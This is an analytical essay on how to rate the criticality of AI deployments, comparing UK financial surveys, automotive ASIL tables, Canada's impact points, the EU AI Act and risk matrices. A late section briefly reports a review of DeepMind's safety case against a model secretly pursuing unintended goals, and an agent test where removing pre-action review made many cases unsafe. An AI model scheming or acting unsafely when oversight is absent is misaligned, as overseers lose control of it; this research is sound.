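In a 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked financial firms in Britain to rate their own AI uses by "materiality", which roughly means how much a use matters. The firms rated 62% of uses as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high, Tech Monitor reported. The high share is close to the federal one, but probably by coincidence, because a bank and a welfare office mean different things by importance.

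In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey by the two authorities, 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, compared with 75% in the 2024 survey of the same title. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. Most of the detailed findings come from only the 105 firms that answered in full, so they describe those firms, not the whole sector.

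According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the ten largest respondents had 43% of all AI systems but 62% of the high-materiality ones. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems and 53% of the high-materiality ones.

These pairs of figures reveal something that neither figure shows alone. If the top ten have 43% of the systems and 62% of the important ones, a system at one of those firms is about 2.2 times as likely to be important as a system elsewhere:

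(62 / 43) / (38 / 57) ≈ 2.2

The same calculation for outside suppliers gives (53 / 39) / (47 / 61) ≈ 1.8. These firms seem to buy their most important systems and build the trivial ones themselves, which is the opposite of what one might expect. A regulator who wants to find critical AI in finance should therefore ask a few large firms about their suppliers. In this case it helps to know the size of the firm using the AI, rather than the firm selling it. Large firms may also just rate more strictly, since they have more staff dedicated to rating.

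The survey also asked about dependence on suppliers, which few financial authorities had examined in any depth. The three biggest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of supplier relationships in that category, and the three biggest suppliers of hosted models accounted for 54% in theirs. Lewis Silkin adds that firms rated many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

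While 80% of firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. If that 2% is of the 105 full responses, it is about two firms. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. This suggests that the 1,578 servers with payment tools in Stein's download figures reflect what developers are building more than what banks allow.

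A firm may rate a system's materiality by how much the system matters to the firm, a weakness that the federal definition mostly avoids. A trading model that could lose the bank £50 million is obviously material. A chatbot that gives bad advice to customers in debt may cost the bank very little, even if some of them lose their homes. The ratings would be more useful for safety if firms had to rate harm to the firm and harm to other people separately.

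### Who can see what

No one organisation has all the facts needed to rate a deployment, and the missing facts differ from one organisation to the next.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Requests, answers and tool calls across all its customers | What people did next, who was harmed, and any use of its open-weight models |
| Deployer | The purpose, the people affected, complaints and outcomes | Whether the same model is failing elsewhere |
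| Regulator | Whatever it has the power to ask for | Uses outside its sector, and changes since the last survey |
| Outsiders | Public tools, published inventories, reported incidents and what companies choose to share | Private systems and failures that nobody reported |

Model developers have the most data on real use but often lack the context to interpret it. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests to its API belong to the same agent session. An agent that seems to act alone may also have a person checking its work later, in software that Anthropic never sees. Stein thinks the highest-stakes uses of agents are probably ones that model providers don't monitor. That is plausible, since a hospital or an army has good reasons to keep its data from a supplier.

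Deployers know most of the facts needed to rate a deployment's criticality. B's operator knows how many people call, how many live alone, and whether nurses can take over. It may not know that the operator of another city's line has just found a dangerous error in the same model. B's operator also has an interest in a low rating, so somebody else should be able to check its answers.

Regulators can demand answers that nobody would volunteer, but getting them takes time. Stein compares monitoring methods and rates surveys and interviews as the best source on private, high-stakes uses, but also the slowest, often lagging by months or a year. Stein therefore suggests scanning public tools first to see what is coming, then asking specific firms about it. Faster reporting may also help. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant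 AI failures and near-misses. Near-misses are especially useful for judging criticality because they show what could have happened.

A regulator's information is also limited by its legal powers. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools which give general information instead of a personal recommendation are outside financial regulation. In the Claude.ai sample, legal and financial guidance was the subject with the highest stakes. Someone who asks a general chatbot whether to cash in her pension may be making one of the most consequential decisions in the data set, but the survey of financial firms wouldn't include it.

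Outside researchers depend heavily on what companies agree to share. Shao and colleagues chose their own questions and reached their own conclusions, but they needed Anthropic to run the analysis. Their results cover one company's chatbot for two weeks and don't show whether people bring more serious problems to other chatbots.

Deployment C, the welfare system, would be missing from all three usage studies because the agency runs the model itself and needs no public tools. If the agency belongs to a state or a city, the federal inventory doesn't cover it either. The agency knows that 400,000 people depend on its decisions, but unless a law makes it publish that fact, outsiders may learn it only from a claimant whose payment has stopped.

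## Combining the measures into one rating

Somebody who knows all the facts about a deployment still has to turn several measures into one decision, such as whether to inspect it this month. Existing methods use a lookup table, a point total, a list of uses, or an average. Each one depends on a judgment about how far a good score on one measure can make up for a bad score on another, and that judgment is easy to miss.

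### The automotive table

ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Under it, engineers start with a hazardous event, which is a fault combined with a driving situation. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights going out on a winding country road at night. Engineers then give the event a separate class for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause harm.

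| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% would |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% would |
| 4 | – | Over 10% | – |

Each measure also has a class 0, for events that are harmless, practically impossible or easy for anyone to control. An event in class 0 on any measure gets no safety level. The others get an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D, the strictest. (These letters have nothing to do with Deployments A, B and C.)

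The standard gives the level for all 36 combinations in a table, but adding the three class numbers produces the same answers. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is ASIL C, 8 is ASIL B and 7 is ASIL A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Suppose a car's steering could lock on a motorway:

| Version of the event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
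| The crash could be fatal, the car is often on motorways, and few drivers could stop safely | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The driver would probably survive | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| The car is on motorways for only 5% of its driving time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| 95% of drivers could stop safely | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| All three changes together | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | ASIL A |

One step down on any measure lowers the level by one, so low scores on some measures can largely offset a high score on another. A fatal event can get no safety level if the situation is very rare and 95% of drivers could cope, because the scores of 3, 1 and 2 add up to only 6.

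An important advantage of the table for rating criticality is that it leaves out how likely the part is to fail. Engineers can also keep safeguards out of the rating. When NHTSA studied systems that keep a car centred in its lane, it ignored backup sensors in the hazard analysis and considered them only when designing protections. But the table doesn't measure the number of people affected or dependence, and it covers reversibility only through the severity of the injury.

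### Canada's points

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which sets the impact levels for automated government decisions, adds up points instead. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the assessment has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

The questions about impact, which cover rights, health, income and reversibility, are worth at most 52 points, compared with 55 for the questions about data. A system with every impact point and no others would score 31% and fall in Level II, where software can decide without a person. A real system that harmful would pick up points elsewhere, but the example shows how far tidy data and a simple algorithm can offset harm to people in the score.

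The Secretariat tells officials to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. An agency that never finds out what happens to its clients can therefore get a better rating than one that investigates and finds harm. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and would encourage agencies to find out.

Safeguards can also lower the rating. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures such as consultation, audit trails and appeals. If a project earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more), its risk score falls by 15%; otherwise it gets no deduction. The deduction would lower a risk score of 96 (57%) to 81.6 (48%), moving the project from Level III to Level II. A person would no longer have to make the final decision, although a wrong decision would do the same harm.

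Two completed assessments show typical scores. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), gave one of its systems 52 points, which put it at Level 2. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists 30 points and Level 1 for a machine-learning system that helps with a claims workload. Neither system earned the deduction. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that departments assess their own projects. But outsiders can see the questions and the result, so they can challenge a doubtful score.

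### The EU's list

The EU's AI Act mostly avoids scoring. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A separate rule covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Deployment C, the welfare system, is clearly on the list, which includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. Deployment B, the triage line, very probably is too, because the list covers the classification of emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients. Deployment A, the marketing-copy platform, isn't on the list. A developer can claim an exemption for a system that only does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. But systems that profile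 people can't be exempted, and C almost certainly profiles claimants.

The European Commission can add a use only if it falls in one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Besides reversibility, Article 7(2) tells the Commission to consider:

- the system's purpose, how widely people use it, and what data it handles
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
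- any harm it has already caused, and any serious concerns about it
- how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall mainly on one group
- whether the people affected can realistically opt out
- whether they are in a weak position compared with the organisation using the system
- the likely benefits
- the remedies and protections that EU law already provides

These criteria cover more than the automotive table does, but the Act doesn't assign them weights. They also include benefits, which matter when deciding whether to allow a triage line but don't make its mistakes any less dangerous. The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, scores harms and benefits separately.

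The Special Competitive Studies Project also objects to relying on a "static list" of uses, since AI changes quickly. A new and dangerous use may go unlisted for years. But an agency can check a list in an afternoon, and can't exempt a listed use by answering a questionnaire optimistically. A regulator could use the list for familiar cases and the criteria for new ones.

### What an average hides

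In the Stanford study of Claude.ai conversations, Shao and colleagues numbered their four tiers from 0 for ephemeral tasks to 3 for high-stakes ones. They compared subjects by the average tier of each subject's tasks, which they called the Task Criticality Index. Legal and financial guidance scored 2.14, software development 1.37 and academic coursework 1.06.

A subject with every task at tier 2 has an index of 2. A subject with a third of its tasks at tier 0 and two-thirds at tier 3 has the same index, since (0 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 2, even though most of its tasks are high-stakes and none of the first subject's are.

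The order of subjects can also depend on the numbers assigned to the tiers. Suppose every task in one subject is at tier 1, while another has 70% of its tasks at tier 0 and 30% at tier 3. The first averages 1 and the second 0.9. But if a tier 3 task counts as 10 instead of 3, the second averages 3 and ranks well above the first. We can't tell from the tier descriptions whether 3 or 10 is right.

An average also falls when harmless work is added. If B started answering 1,000 calls a day about clinic opening hours, its average tier would drop by roughly half, but the same number of callers would still be having heart attacks. The number of tasks in the top tier is a better measure for finding dangerous uses. The average is more useful for describing the typical conversation, which is closer to what Shao and colleagues wanted to know.

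Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, try to rank AI harms without assigning numbers to severity levels. They use only the order of the levels and measure how concentrated each kind of harm is among them. They explain that their measure is a linear transformation of an existing index based on average ranks. But an average of ranks treats the steps between ranks as equal, so it isn't clear that their method avoids assigning numbers to the levels.

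### Cox's case against risk matrices

The best-known criticism of combining ordered categories is about risk matrices, grids of likelihood against severity like the one the Department of Defense uses. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, points out that organisations use them in areas as different as terrorism and highway construction, although hardly anyone has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

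Many organisations number the severity and likelihood categories and multiply the two numbers. This can rank hazards wrongly, because the numbers give only the order of the categories, not the distance between them. Suppose one hazard scores 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, and another scores 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so the second hazard ranks higher. But if each step on either scale means a tenfold increase, the risks are proportional to 10⁵ × 10¹ = 1,000,000 and 10² × 10³ = 100,000, so the first hazard has ten times the risk of the second.

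Using colours or words instead of numbers doesn't solve this, as Cox showed with a four-cell grid. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his example. The grid rates a hazard "medium" if either its frequency or its severity is high, and "low" if neither is. Suppose that both run from 0 to 1, that values of 0.5 or more are high, and that frequency = 0.75 − severity, so more severe hazards are rarer.

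| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Risk (severity × frequency) | Grid's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

Y has four times the risk of X but gets the lower rating. The riskier hazard gets the lower rating in almost any pair on this line, because every "low" hazard on it has a risk above 0.125 and every "medium" one has a risk of 0.125 or less. A regulator would therefore do better to choose between the two hazards at random than to rely on their ratings.

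The same problem could affect criticality ratings, even though criticality leaves out the chance of failure. The most severe harms often threaten the fewest people, as they do among C's claimants, so severity tends to rise as exposure falls. This pattern causes the problem in Cox's example.

#### How much the criticism matters

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, but the matrix still put the real infections in broadly the right order. The researchers got a clear error only after adding four invented infections. They conclude that the problem is real but limited, and that people should use a matrix to inform their decisions without relying on it alone.

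Their test offers only limited reassurance. The "true" order of risks depended on their own judgment, because they had to give each severity category a number to calculate it, from 10 for very low to 100,000 for very high. The "low" category also contained infections whose calculated risks differed by a factor of 1,000.

Others defend the matrix as a way to communicate. Talbot (2018) accepts the limits Cox identified but finds matrices very effective for getting results quickly in a workshop. A version with bigger cells for bigger risks, in the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, helped members of the public correctly answer 11 of 18 questions comparing risks, though guessing would get about nine right on average if each question had two possible answers.

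*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the categories with real quantities and probability distributions. That is good advice where the quantities exist, such as the number of claimants or the days until an eviction, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how much worse a death is than an eviction.

Cox's objection only partly applies to the automotive table. Its upper exposure classes are roughly ten times apart, and so are its controllability classes if we count the drivers who would fail to avoid the harm. Adding class numbers on such a scale is like adding logarithms, so it is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. But the table then implies that one fatal event is as bad as about ten with severe injuries. That is a moral judgment, and people who look up a level in the table may not realise they are making it.

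### When the worst score should decide

A low score can fairly offset a high one only when both describe steps towards the same harm. For example, if hardly any of B's callers are seriously ill, a wrong answer is less likely to reach someone it could kill. But C's low score for dependence doesn't help a claimant whose payment C has wrongly suspended, and including that score in an average would still make C look safer.

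Using the worst score avoids this. The United Nations guide treats an impact as severe if it is severe on any one of its criteria. But a bad score on some measures isn't enough by itself to make a deployment critical. A misspelt advertisement may reach ten million people, and they can't unsee it, so it could get the worst score for both affected population and reversibility. An assessor should therefore check severity first. If the worst credible harm to one person is trivial and small harms can't add up to a large one, the assessor can stop there. Otherwise, the deployment's rating is its worst score on any measure.

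Shao and colleagues use something like this rule for single tasks, since either irreversibility or a major impact can put a task in their top tier. They average only when they compare subjects.

The rule puts many deployments in the top group without ranking them for inspection. One overcautious score can also put a harmless system there, whereas an average would have diluted the mistake. For a first sorting, overrating a system is usually better than underrating it, because an unnecessary inspection wastes a few days, while a danger may go unnoticed until somebody dies.

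### Two recent applications to AI

In the April 2026 paper *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewers applied the three automotive measures to an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm inside the company by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers rated how critical this internal deployment was because DeepMind hadn't done so.

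They rated severity at the highest level because the possible harms included attacks on critical infrastructure and disruption of Google's services worldwide. They said exposure "could be high" if staff across Google used the model, but DeepMind hadn't defined "internal deployment". They considered controllability uncertain because hidden behaviour is hard to notice. They judged that the three measures together pointed towards high criticality.

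The review doesn't give an ASIL, but the table shows how much the missing facts matter. With severity at 3, exposure at 3 or 4, and controllability at 2 or 3, the total ranges from 8 to 10, which is ASIL B to ASIL D. The high severity is also partly due to the subject, since DeepMind's argument was about severe harm. A description of who uses the model and what it can reach would narrow the rating. Khlaaf (2023) similarly argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can practically assess the risk of general-purpose models until someone defines the conditions in which they will operate.

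AURA-Eval, the test of AI agents by Shang and colleagues, breaks risk down for single actions. Its six dimensions are close to the measures for whole deployments:

| Dimension in AURA-Eval | Nearest measure for a deployment |
|---|---|
| Harm intensity | Severity |
| Scale | Affected population |
| Target susceptibility | Severity for a vulnerable person |
| System dependency | Dependence |
| Oversight | Controllability |
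| Reversibility | Reversibility |

Changes to oversight had an especially large effect. Removing the chance to review an action before it took effect made 52.3% of the previously safe cases unsafe. Some agents may have done the same thing in both versions and relied on the review to catch it.

Shang and colleagues left combinations of dimensions to future research, so their results can't show whether large scale and weak oversight together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. An agent can also become more careful when the stakes rise, so how often it acts unsafely doesn't measure how critical the action is.

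### Rating the three deployments

#### By the automotive table

To use the table for Deployments A, B and C, we can read exposure as the share of cases in which a failure could cause the harm, and controllability as the share of failures that someone corrects in time. We assume that 3% of B's callers have an emergency, that 20% of C's claimants are already behind on rent, and that 0.5% of C's claimants would die without medicine they could no longer afford after a failure. We also assume that nobody checks B's or C's output, and we treat losing a home like a severe injury.

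| Event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loses a customer some sales | 0 | – | – | – | None |
| B tells a caller with a heart attack to rest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| C causes an eviction | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| C causes a death | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |

If each deployment is rated by its strictest level, B and C tie at ASIL C. But B rises to ASIL D and ranks first if more than 10% of its calls are emergencies, and it falls to ASIL B and ranks second if fewer than 1% are.

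C's agency could also lower its level by splitting the claimants who are behind on rent into four groups of 5% and rating an eviction in each group as a separate event. Each event would then total only 8, or ASIL B. An assessor should therefore group everyone who could suffer the same harm from the same fault.

#### By points

The Government of Canada (2025) requires its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire, only for systems that help to make administrative decisions about clients, so A would be outside its scope and B might be. The questionnaire is still free for others to use. The points below are invented, but the maximum for each area is real. B and C get the same points for everything except data, where C gets more because it combines income and family records from several sources, while B uses only what callers tell it.

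| Area | Maximum | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Data | 55 | 6 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 169 | 30 (18%) | 96 (57%) | 121 (72%) |
| Level | | I | III | III |

C ranks first only because of its data score. If B's operator linked the calls to medical records and B's data score rose by more than 25 points, B would overtake C. C would also fall behind B if its agency didn't know the answers to questions worth 40 of C's points. C's score would then drop to 81, or 48%, which would put it at Level II.

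#### By the worst score

For the worst-score method, suppose each measure is scored from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most worrying. B's operator has laid off its nurses, so callers have no one else to call.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Affected population | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Dependence | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Controllability | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Rating | 1 | 4 | 4 |

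A is rated 1 because the assessor checks severity first and stops there. Without that check, A's huge audience would give it the same rating as B and C. One way to break the tie between B and C is to compare their next-worst scores. From worst to best, B has 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and C has 4, 4, 3, 3, 1, so B ranks above C.

Reversing this order would take two changes. If the assessor finds it credible that C could kill a claimant, C's severity and reversibility both rise to 4, but B still ranks first because its lowest score is higher than C's. If B's operator also rehires the nurses, B's dependence falls to 1 and C moves ahead.

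#### Compared with revenue

| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue for the model's developer | $10.95 million | $10,950 | Nothing | A, B, C |
| Automotive table | No level | ASIL C | ASIL C | B and C tie, then A |
| Canada's points | Level I | Level III | Level III | C, B, A |
| Worst score, with the tie-break | 1 | 4 | 4 | B, C, A |

A ranks last under all three methods but first by revenue. Its last place doesn't depend on the finer assumptions, since it could gain 50 points on the Canadian questionnaire and still rank behind B. It would move up only if customers used it for something more dangerous.

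The order of B and C is much less certain, so a regulator shouldn't rely on any one method to choose between them. The automotive table suggests an easy way to learn more. Before sending an inspector, the regulator could ask B's operator how many of last month's callers needed an ambulance.
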